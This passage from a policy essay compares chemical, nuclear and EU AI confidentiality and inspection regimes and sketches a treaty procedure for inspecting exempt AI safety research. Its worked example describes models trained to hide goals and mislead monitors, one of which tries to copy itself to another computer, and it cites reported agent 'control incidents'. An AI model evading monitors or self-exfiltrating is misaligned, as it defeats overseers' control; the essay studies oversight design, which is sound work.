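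A separate problem with the executive order, according to the Federation of American Scientists, is that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch an error. The NSA is in some ways well placed to judge models, since it knows a great deal about real attacks and can protect secret tests. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might find a model's hacking ability useful as well as dangerous.

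The federation proposes bringing in research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, and because they cannot take much outside work, they do not depend on AI companies for money. Officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take up scarce time in a 30-day review, but it seems worthwhile because outsiders cannot inspect the decision. The proposal would protect the assessment from the companies' influence better than from the Pentagon's, because the Pentagon already pays these centres and includes the NSA.

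The White House has also added another layer of control. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In December, its officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. The companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have an independent committee meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*). Auditors hired by the companies would be less exposed to White House pressure than the institute's staff, but they would have an obvious reason not to upset their clients.

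Congress could give the tester firmer legal standing. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. In June, Anthropic asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Any such law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

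### The British debate on a legal duty

Britain has been discussing a statute for longer. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal obligations and make the institute independent of ministers. The government then delayed the bill. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still defended the voluntary system, but eWeek reported later that summer that Britain was considering statutory testing.

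Narayan's case became weaker in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, although a British testing law might not have made the company provide it either. A company can also respond to a new duty by delaying its launch in Britain, as Apple and Meta delayed some AI products in the European Union.

The June restrictions drew attention to another weakness, Britain's dependence on American models. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 before it became unavailable. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building its own AI capacity. A testing law would not have kept Fable 5 available, because Parliament can forbid the sale of an American model but cannot make Washington allow its export.

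Parliament could require testing without giving anyone a new power to block a model. Developers would have to submit models they planned to sell in Britain and would be fined for refusing or for hiding known weaknesses, but they would still decide when to launch. In the illustrative example, this would keep the cost of disclosure at $10 million and raise the cost of concealment. It would not stop a developer that discovered a grave danger from launching anyway. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission tell a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine a provider that refuses.

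If Britain wanted a similar power, it would have to decide who should hold that power. The institute's engineers know the most about the models, but developers might tell them less if the engineers could also ban a product. A minister would answer to Parliament, but might hesitate to block a company that had just promised to build data centres in Britain. The institute could instead send its evidence to a separate regulator, with a quick appeal to a court that could hear secret evidence in private.

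## How international bodies already receive secret declarations

The testing agreements rest on trust between a company and one or two friendly governments. For decades, chemical and nuclear companies have let international inspectors see their secrets under binding treaties, even though rival governments are also members. Since August 2026, the European Union has also been able to enforce disclosure rules on developers of the most capable AI models.

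### Chemical declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and almost every state belongs to it. It bans chemical weapons but cannot ban every ingredient, because many have legitimate uses. For example, ink makers buy thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas in one reaction. So each government collects figures from its chemical companies and declares them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them.

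The convention also allows some research on the weapons themselves. A state may make nerve agents to test gas masks, as long as it declares the facility and never holds more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for medical or other non-military research does not have to declare its production. Such research resembles exempt safety research, except that inspectors can weigh what the laboratory has made.

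The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex) sets out the treaty's rules on secrets. The organisation may request only the minimum information it needs. Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's director-general judges that a leak could harm that state or the working of the convention. According to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), staff mark a document Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected based on how much damage a leak could do and how much advantage it could give the recipient.

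OPCW employees see only what they need to know, and a written description of each job specifies which secrets its holder may see. The OPCW gives a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities on that state's territory. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, although the annex's own ban on disclosure has no end date. Inspectors may not keep records of anything they happen to see that is unrelated to the convention.

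The OPCW routinely gives each state's initial and annual declarations to other governments, which need them to judge whether that state is complying. A government that receives a confidential document must protect it at the level the OPCW has set, and must explain how it does so if asked. The public gets only general information that the members have agreed to release, unless the state concerned consents to more. The annex does not mention the company's consent, so a company has to rely on its government to refuse further release.

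The rules on leaks protect companies less well. The director-general must investigate if a state alleges a breach or if there is enough other evidence of one. He can discipline an employee responsible for a leak and, in serious cases, waive the immunity that would otherwise prevent prosecution. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that loses a valuable formula cannot expect compensation from it.

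The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission hears disputes that involve both a state and the organisation. Members revised its procedures as recently as November 2022, according to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page, but there is no public sign that it has ever settled a case. This may be because the rules work well, or because companies can rarely prove where a leak began.

### Managed access to a chemical plant

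The Confidentiality Annex lets a state point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to an inspection. The convention's inspection rules develop this into a procedure called managed access, in which the state hides these items while inspectors check what is relevant.

The procedure matters most in a challenge inspection, which a member can request at almost any site on another member's territory if it suspects cheating. The inspected state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and admit only one inspector to an especially secret room. It must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that anything it keeps hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation.

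Suppose inspectors suspect that a company is making an ingredient for nerve agents in a building where it also develops a new pesticide. The company covers the control panels, which show the temperatures and pressures of its secret process. The inspectors take a sample from the reactor and analyse it with software that identifies only the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention. They learn whether the sample contains any of those chemicals but not what else is in it, so the company's recipe stays secret.

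The state can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random. If four of a site's 40 similar buildings contain evidence of weapons work, inspectors who enter ten have about a 70% chance of entering at least one of the four. If only one building does, the chance falls to 25%. The method works only if the state can't predict the choice or move the evidence during the inspection.

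No state seems ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so managed access has not been tested in the most hostile setting it was meant for. The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections at declared industrial plants, but most of the operators expected inspectors and probably had nothing to hide.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system of accounts and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but the five recognised nuclear powers need not. During negotiations in 1967, Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear members objected to this difference, partly because inspectors would see their companies' trade secrets but not those of competitors in the nuclear-armed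 states.

The nuclear powers later accepted some inspections voluntarily, though on easier terms. Under its agreement with the IAEA, Britain may remove a facility from the agency's list at any time for national security reasons (UK government, 2018).

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for safeguards agreements with non-nuclear states, requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with a few exceptions. It may give specific information to its 35-state Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the agency's duties require. It may also publish summaries of the material under safeguards if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. The IAEA made the same basic promise to Iran as to countries that nobody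 suspected.

A state that considers the design of a nuclear plant particularly sensitive can ask the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to examine the drawings on the state's premises instead of sending them to Vienna. The state must keep the drawings available for further examination. Inspectors can take away their conclusions, and the agency doesn't have to guard a copy.

Other governments therefore usually receive conclusions rather than the underlying accounts. The agency reports to the board each year on how safeguards worked and publishes a shorter statement. It reveals much more when it has doubts about a state. In May 2025, for example, it told the board that Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the press reported the figure almost immediately. If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security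 Council. A state that cooperates can keep more of its secrets, so it has some reason to cooperate.

The agency has also faced accusations of leaking. In June 2010 Iran barred two inspectors, claiming they had improperly disclosed information and falsely reported that equipment was missing from a laboratory in Tehran. The agency stood by the inspectors and their report. Iran did not have to prove its claim, because a safeguards agreement lets a state object to particular inspectors. A state can use this power to keep out spies, but also to get rid of inspectors who ask good questions.

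### American spying through the UN inspections in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its experts and much of its equipment, and gave it intelligence, including photographs from an American U-2 spy plane. The inspectors needed this help because Iraq was deceiving them and did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

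From about 1996, UNSCOM teams secretly listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi units they suspected of moving evidence before inspections. UNSCOM's leaders had approved this, and it arguably fell within their task. But some of these units also protected Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could help a government that wanted to overthrow him. UNSCOM relied on American, British and Israeli specialists to interpret what it collected, so it could not control how their governments used the information.

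The United States also spied without telling UNSCOM. In March 1999 Barton Gellman reported in the Washington Post that American intelligence had hidden listening devices in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, and had used them for nearly three years to collect Iraqi military communications. Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and classified documents. In January, American officials had told the New York Times that spies had worked on the inspection teams, but said the purpose was to find weapons. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM at the time, denied knowingly helping any country to spy.

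The reports' effect on trust is hard to separate from the rest of the dispute. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, and it stopped cooperating in 1998, before these reports appeared. The inspectors left that December, just before the United States and Britain bombed some of the security units they had been studying. But the reports showed that Iraq's accusation, however self-serving, was at least partly true, and UNSCOM never returned to Iraq.

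In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the UN and not for the governments that had supplied them. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them inspection findings in exchange. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after the last UN weapons inspections there.

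The OPCW's rules for staff would have prevented only part of this. A state that knows the inspectors' names beforehand can object to a suspected spy, but the names won't help it find a device hidden inside a camera relay. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets a state examine the inspectors' equipment when they arrive. An inspectorate that borrows equipment or analysts from one powerful member would still have trouble convincing the others that this member learns nothing extra.

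### Confidential reports to the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act's *Chapter V* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, so the notice may come while the model is still in training.

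The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and protect the model against theft. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, it must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A voluntary code of practice details these duties. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) calls for evaluations throughout a model's life, so they should begin well before release.

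According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs the code must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The company has two days to report that a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that does not sign must explain how else it will meet its legal duties. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies submit all these documents through EU SEND, a channel designed to keep them confidential and prove who sent them.

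Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects companies' trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with a foreign regulator under an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy. The article does not require the developer's consent for this sharing, so its protection is weaker than the originator control that intelligence agencies use.

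If documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request the weights, the source code and access to the computers that run the model, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The office can also order the developer to stop logging what the testers do, which the UK institute could only request. Before appointing outside experts, the European Commission has to check their security and any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous year.

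The regulation also covers cases where a developer facing a fine needs to see evidence that may contain a competitor's secrets, a problem that secret inspections would raise in any country. If the Commission relies on one developer's documents to accuse another of poor security, the accused company's employees get copies with the secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the accused company names in advance, can normally read the full documents, perhaps only in the Commission's building. They may not tell the company what they saw, and for three years after the investigation they must inform the Commission if they take a job with that company or a competitor.

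The AI Office received its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. They include corrective orders and fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably wrong because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

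The Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Mondaq, one set asked about security, independent testing and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though a senior official reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model.

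It is unclear how much testing the AI Office can do so far. In September etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that the office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. That channel may be especially useful because a document request reveals little about a model the developer omits from its answer.

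The EU AI Act has a large gap for research. The testing power in Article 92 covers only general-purpose models, and the definition of these in Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Another article exempts models developed solely for scientific research. A laboratory that never sells a model could therefore do a lot of dangerous work without having to show it to the AI Office.

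### The three systems compared

| | OPCW | IAEA | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to declare | States declare listed chemicals and the plants that handle them, above set quantities | Non-nuclear states declare their nuclear material and facilities | Developers notify models with systemic risk and report serious incidents |
| Recipient | The OPCW's staff, through each government | The IAEA's staff, through each government | The European Commission, directly from the company |
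| Right to inspect | Routine visits to declared sites, and challenge inspections elsewhere | Regular inspections, with wider access in states that have accepted an additional protocol | Tests of models on the market, with access up to that of the developer's staff |
| Onward sharing | Declarations go to other members, which must protect them | Specific information may go to the board when necessary | EU authorities, and foreign regulators with a confidentiality agreement |
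| Public output | General information, or more if the state consents | A yearly statement, and summaries if the states concerned agree | Training-data summaries published by developers; no general duty to publish test results |
| Sanction | Loss of treaty rights, collective measures or referral to the UN | Report to the Security Council, loss of assistance or suspension from the agency | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

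The nuclear system works partly because inspectors can measure the material. If a plant receives 100 kg of plutonium and ships out 60 kg, about 40 kg should still be there, and the operator has to explain any large shortfall. This method would not work for a model's weights. A laboratory can give away a copy and still have the original, so counting declared models would not reveal a hidden one.

Managed access also works best when inspectors are looking for specific materials. Chemical inspectors can ignore most of a company's secrets because they know which molecules to look for. AI models have no comparable list of forbidden contents, so inspectors would find it harder to decide what a laboratory could safely keep hidden.

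Nuclear inspectors also benefit because plants take years to build and leave traces that a cotton swab can pick up long after work has stopped. AI research needs physical sites too, and a large data centre is hard to hide. But an inspector walking through one can't tell by looking at the computers whether they are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. The laboratory can also move its work to another data centre over a network.

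Rules on classification, staff and onward sharing can work without a physical material to control, and the EU already applies similar ones to AI. But good secrecy rules may not be enough to win agreement if inspections can't reliably catch cheating. In the 1990s, states negotiated an inspection protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons and made good progress on confidentiality rules much like the OPCW's. Biology was harder to inspect than chemistry because a small sample of a microbe can grow into a large stock, and a vaccine factory can use the same tanks as a weapons programme. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence and business secrets at risk.

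## Adapting the procedure to exempt safety research

A government tester usually receives a nearly finished model from a company that wants to sell it. An inspector of exempt research would arrive partway through a project that may never lead to a product. The laboratory may have something to hide, and the inspector might report to a rival government. Some of what the two institutes have learned would still apply.

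### What carries over from model testing

A finished model stays the same while testers examine it, but a team studying how models deceive people might train 30 versions, abandon most of them and change its question halfway through. One test at the end would miss nearly all of this work, so the laboratory would have to report several times during the project. The UK institute ran the same jailbreak on two versions of Claude. An inspector could likewise run the same test on successive models from one project to see whether a dangerous skill was growing.

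A launch date gives testers a deadline, and after it there is less reason for secrecy. Research has no such date, so a treaty would have to name other events that trigger disclosure, such as the start of a large training run, a change in the project's purpose or an accident. The wording of these triggers would matter. In the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google called a public release "experimental", and a laboratory could similarly call a training run a rehearsal. A trigger based on the amount of computing used would be harder to dispute.

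OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent within a day because it wanted a safe product, whereas a laboratory doing banned work wants inspectors to believe it is complying. Rules on deleting copies, supervising contractors and containing agents would help with either kind of laboratory. Protecting laboratories that disclose violations promptly might also help, because one that has broken a rule by mistake may prefer to admit it. But inspectors could not let the laboratory choose what they see, so they would need some evidence from elsewhere, such as the data centre's electricity use or interviews with former employees.

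The procedure is hardest to adapt for disclosure to a rival government. Even Britain lost early access to an American model for a time, so goodwill would be a poor basis for disclosure between Washington and Beijing. Joint testing practice on public models carries over best because it exposes no secrets. For anything more sensitive, the parties would need to agree beforehand on a duty to disclose. They would also need the kind of rules on inspectors' loyalties and equipment that UNSCOM lacked in Iraq.

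### A draft treaty that restricts research

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming much more capable than people. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, but the MIRI draft gives much more detail on how inspectors would check compliance.

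The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10^22, so hobbyists would rarely need approval.

Before a run that needs approval, the laboratory must report all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. A new international body, the Coalition Technical Body, can examine the code and data under supervision, and a log records who looked at what. Inspectors may not take any data away, but the technical body can demand copies of the model during and after training. The draft therefore protects a laboratory's data better than its weights, which are usually the more valuable secret. It also leaves the details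 of monitoring to an unwritten annex.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods can make up for a limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a laboratory would need only about 3.7 × 10^22 calculations to do what had once taken 10^24. The treaty would have to lower its limit to match and eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

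The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover better AI chips and methods of training across many sites, which would help a violator avoid detection. The technical body would classify restricted research as prohibited or controlled. Controlled research could go ahead, but the government concerned would have to make it available for review.

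Controlled research is the draft's closest equivalent to exempt safety research. Under the article on training, the technical body can approve exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the 10^24 limit. But the article on research does not mention safety, so a safety project that also made models more capable would apparently be restricted like any other. This choice is defensible because a cheaper training method is just as useful to a rival whatever its inventor intended.

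To find hidden research, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, which makes interviews feasible. Whistleblowers could ask for asylum, and companies could not use nondisclosure agreements against them.

The technical body has to protect commercial and state secrets, but it must also give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, without filtering. An American company could therefore keep a method secret from Brazil, for example, but not from China. This follows from the draft's assumption that neither power would trust a verdict it could not check. Sharing a list of chips does little harm, but sharing a working jailbreak is riskier because the treaty lets people go on using existing AI services,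 and the jailbreak might work on them.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but each one needs the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, three-quarters of the council must vote to stop a challenge inspection. The MIRI draft also gives the inspected country 24 hours to open the site. Officials can search people and vehicles that leave during that time, but that would not stop a laboratory from deleting a model or sending it elsewhere over a network.

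Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency. A small channel for disclosing safety research could be one such measure, and governments could try it without first agreeing to halt AI development.

### Which safety research rivals could share

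Some kinds of safety research are much easier to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of working with a rival. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

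They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification methods and common protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly confirms a claim that one side has made, and a protocol mostly records what both sides already know, but evaluating whether a model can help make a biological weapon may require secret knowledge about weapons. The ranking seems right, though it rests on argument and examples rather than measurements. It means the testing agreements are a prototype for one of the harder kinds of cooperation, which Britain and the United States could manage because they are allies.

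Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Engineers might similarly be able to share a method for shutting down a runaway AI agent if they could describe it without describing the agent.

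AI safety methods are often hard to separate from the systems they protect. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This helps the model refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the model more useful. Reviewers deciding who may see a project should therefore ask what a reader could do with the method, as well as what the researchers wanted it for.

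### Checking a claim without seeing all the data

An inspector who checks only whether a laboratory trained a model on the data it declared can catch a lie while learning much less than one who asks which data the laboratory used. Bucknall and colleagues compare such narrow checks with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed can inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own.

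For AI, the check could start with a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that standard software can compute from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely. The laboratory would give the inspectorate the fingerprints of its code and data before training. An inspector who later looked at the files could tell whether they were the originals, and the inspectorate would not have to store a copy.

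A matching fingerprint does not prove that the laboratory trained the model on those files. To check, the inspectors could ask for two copies of the model saved at different points in training, repeat the declared steps from the earlier copy, and see whether they get the later one. The MIRI draft includes this kind of rerun among its methods for checking how a laboratory uses its chips.

A rerun rarely matches exactly, since chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Inspectors would have to allow a small difference, and someone cheating might hide something within that margin. Accidents are even harder to reproduce. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at NIST's May workshop pointed out that an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions.

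The two sides would also have to trust the equipment. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a country helping to design a verification system could plant a "verification backdoor" that lets it fake compliance. They suggest developing the system in the open and paying people to find flaws. Inspectors might also notice a data centre's security arrangements while checking its chips, which is a good reason to use sealed instruments wherever possible.

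These methods catch false statements about declared models but not models that a laboratory leaves undeclared. To find those, inspectors could count computing time, because a chip can't be used for anything else while it is doing declared work. If a laboratory's chips did much more work than its declared projects needed, the laboratory would have to explain the difference.

Somebody with the right expertise would have to read a project's method to decide whether it was safety research. Even a perfect count would not be enough, because a laboratory could truthfully declare its data, method and computing and still be doing work that the treaty bans.

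### Reporting accidents before release

In October 2026 the American government extended voluntary reporting to unreleased models. The US institute and two security agencies issued ten practices that cover training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices are meant particularly for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and for other high-risk systems that are not public. Many models in exempt research would fit this description.

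The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's rules or security. A "near-miss" is an action that nearly does this. National Law Review reports that, once laboratories have met any legal reporting duties, the agencies ask them to share both kinds of event voluntarily with the US institute and a security centre at the NSA. The reports should focus on what the agent did and why.

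Laboratories should also keep the evidence an investigator would need, including the model's weights, copies saved during training, its written reasoning, and records of actions that the system blocked. The logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant. Investigators should confirm the main facts with people and with AI models from a different family, since a model from the same family might share the faults of the one it is checking. A treaty inspector could use nearly all of this material to check a research project, even if nothing had gone wrong.

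The definition would need to change, however. The guidance counts an action as instructed if somebody deliberately built the hidden behaviour into the model. This makes sense if the aim is to separate an agent's own misbehaviour from sabotage. But safety researchers sometimes train models to misbehave on purpose, and if one of those models escaped its test environment, that might not count as a control incident. A treaty should require a report whenever a model crosses the project's boundary, whatever the cause.

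The guidance also sets no firm deadline for the voluntary reports. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company counted about 30 incidents that four leading developers disclosed between July and October. About half affected an outside party. OpenAI told Australia about one breach after 84 days, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The writer has a commercial interest in the subject, but both delays are long.

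Deadlines suit some information better than others. Slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish a formal report to a designated authority from the continuing exchange of lessons among companies, researchers and governments. A treaty could require the formal report within days and leave the exchange voluntary. NIST is still working out what each should contain and, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, plans to examine how organisations should keep logs and share technical evidence about AI incidents.

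### A possible procedure

No government has adopted or tried the following procedure, which combines parts of the testing agreements, the MIRI draft, the work on cooperation between rivals and the October guidance. It assumes that a treaty already limits AI development and that an international inspectorate exists.

| Step | Main choice | How it could fail | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
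| Register the project | Every project, or only those above a computing limit | A laboratory splits one project into several small ones | "Separate" projects share staff, code or chips |
| Declare methods and computing use | Full files, or a summary with fingerprints | The declaration omits failed runs or side projects | The data centre's records show more computing than the declaration |
| Classify the hazard | The laboratory decides, or an outside reviewer does | The laboratory exaggerates the danger to keep readers out | It claims the highest rating far more often than similar laboratories |
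| Admit a few readers | Neutral staff only, or also experts chosen by rivals | A reader leaks the material or takes it home | A passage marked for one reader turns up elsewhere |
| Inspect a sample | At random, or wherever something looks suspicious | Inspectors do not recognise banned work | They miss violations that their own managers have planted |
| Report a bare verdict to all parties | Pass or fail, or also "could not tell" | Political pressure turns a doubt into a pass | The final verdict differs from the inspectors' draft |
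| Publish later | On a fixed date, or once the danger has passed | Temporary secrecy becomes permanent | Review dates go by without a decision |

Suppose a laboratory plans an exempt project called Heron. The laboratory will train 12 small models to pursue a hidden goal and then test whether monitoring software can catch them. Training each model takes 3 × 10^22 calculations, so the whole project takes 3.6 × 10^23.

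The laboratory registers Project Heron before the first run. The entry lists the project's purpose, site, expected computing, end date and the person responsible. The treaty's limit applies to the project's total computing. If it applied to each run separately, the laboratory could stay below it by training more models of a smaller size.

Next, the laboratory declares its methods and deposits fingerprints of the code and data. It asks for the highest hazard rating for everything, because Heron's training examples could teach someone to build a model that evades real monitors. An outside reviewer rates each document separately, so one dangerous file doesn't keep the whole project secret. The reviewer agrees with the laboratory about the examples but gives the computing records and the description of the tests a lower rating.

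Four people may read Heron's files: two experts from the inspectorate, one chosen by the laboratory's government and one by a rival government. They read the files at the laboratory and cannot take copies. Each reader's login covers only the files that person needs and expires after the visit, as Hurel and colleagues recommend for outside testers. The rival government's expert can see the computing records and watch the reruns, while the inspectorate's experts read the dangerous training examples.

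The inspectorate then picks projects at random, and Heron is one of them. The data centre's records show that the laboratory used 5 × 10^23 calculations, well above the 3.6 × 10^23 it declared. The laboratory explains that four failed training runs used another 1.2 × 10^23 and testing used the remaining 2 × 10^22. It hadn't thought that failed runs counted towards the total. The inspectors find saved copies of the four failed models, and the figures add up.

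They also pick one of the 12 successful runs and repeat a tenth of it. This takes 3 × 10^21 calculations, or about two days on 16 H100 chips, and the result is close enough to the laboratory's saved copy. But the inspectorate's experts read the code and find that an engineer has changed the training method to save money. The change cuts the computing needed by a third and would probably work on much larger models.

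The MIRI draft restricts this kind of research, although the engineer was only trying to stay within budget. The draft requires each country to have a secure system for reporting and containing such accidents. The laboratory seals the code, returns to the old method and reports the discovery. The inspectors do not treat it as cheating. The rival's expert has seen that the rerun matched but has not seen the code.

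A month later, one of Heron's models tries to copy itself to another computer. The researchers had trained it to mislead its monitors, but they had not trained it to copy itself. They stop the other models, preserve the evidence and report a near miss within three days. If the model had reached a computer in another country, the laboratory's government would also have had to warn that country, perhaps through something like the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September.

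The inspectorate tells all the parties that Heron is "within the exemption, after one correction", without saying what the correction was. Some governments will find this unsatisfactory, but other researchers would learn from even a vague description, such as "a cheaper training method", that there was something to look for.

After 18 months, the laboratory publishes how well each kind of monitor performed. The training examples stay secret until the makers of the monitors have had time to improve their products, and a reviewer reconsiders this secrecy each year. The cheaper training method remains sealed as long as the treaty lasts, because every reason for restricting it still applies.

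### How many inspections and how many readers

More inspections catch more cheating, but they also expose secrets to more people. Suppose, for illustration, that laboratories have registered 40 projects, two of which hide banned work, and inspectors choose ten at random. The chance that they miss both is 30/40 × 29/39, or about 56%, so they have a 44% chance of selecting at least one.

This assumes that inspectors recognise banned work when they see it. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the two projects falls to about 24%. Better inspectors might therefore be more useful than additional ones. The inspectorate could measure inspectors' skill by planting violations in practice projects, much as a developer might plant weaknesses in a model before a test.

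Repeated sampling also helps. If the two laboratories continue the banned work and the inspectors draw a fresh sample of ten each year, the chance of selecting at least one of the projects rises to 69% after two years and 83% after three. That may be enough to deter a slow programme, but it does little against a laboratory that needs only six months to finish the work.

Suppose each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking something in a year, independently of the others. With 20 readers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%. With 200 readers it is 63%. The risk also grows the longer the information must stay secret. If the same 20 readers all remember what they saw for five years, the chance of a leak over that period is about 39%.

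The next table assumes two readers for each inspected project, and that nobody reads more than one.

| Projects inspected, out of 40 | Chance of selecting at least one of the two | Readers | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 20 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 76% | 40 | 18% |
| 27 | 90% | 54 | 24% |
| 40 | 100% | 80 | 33% |

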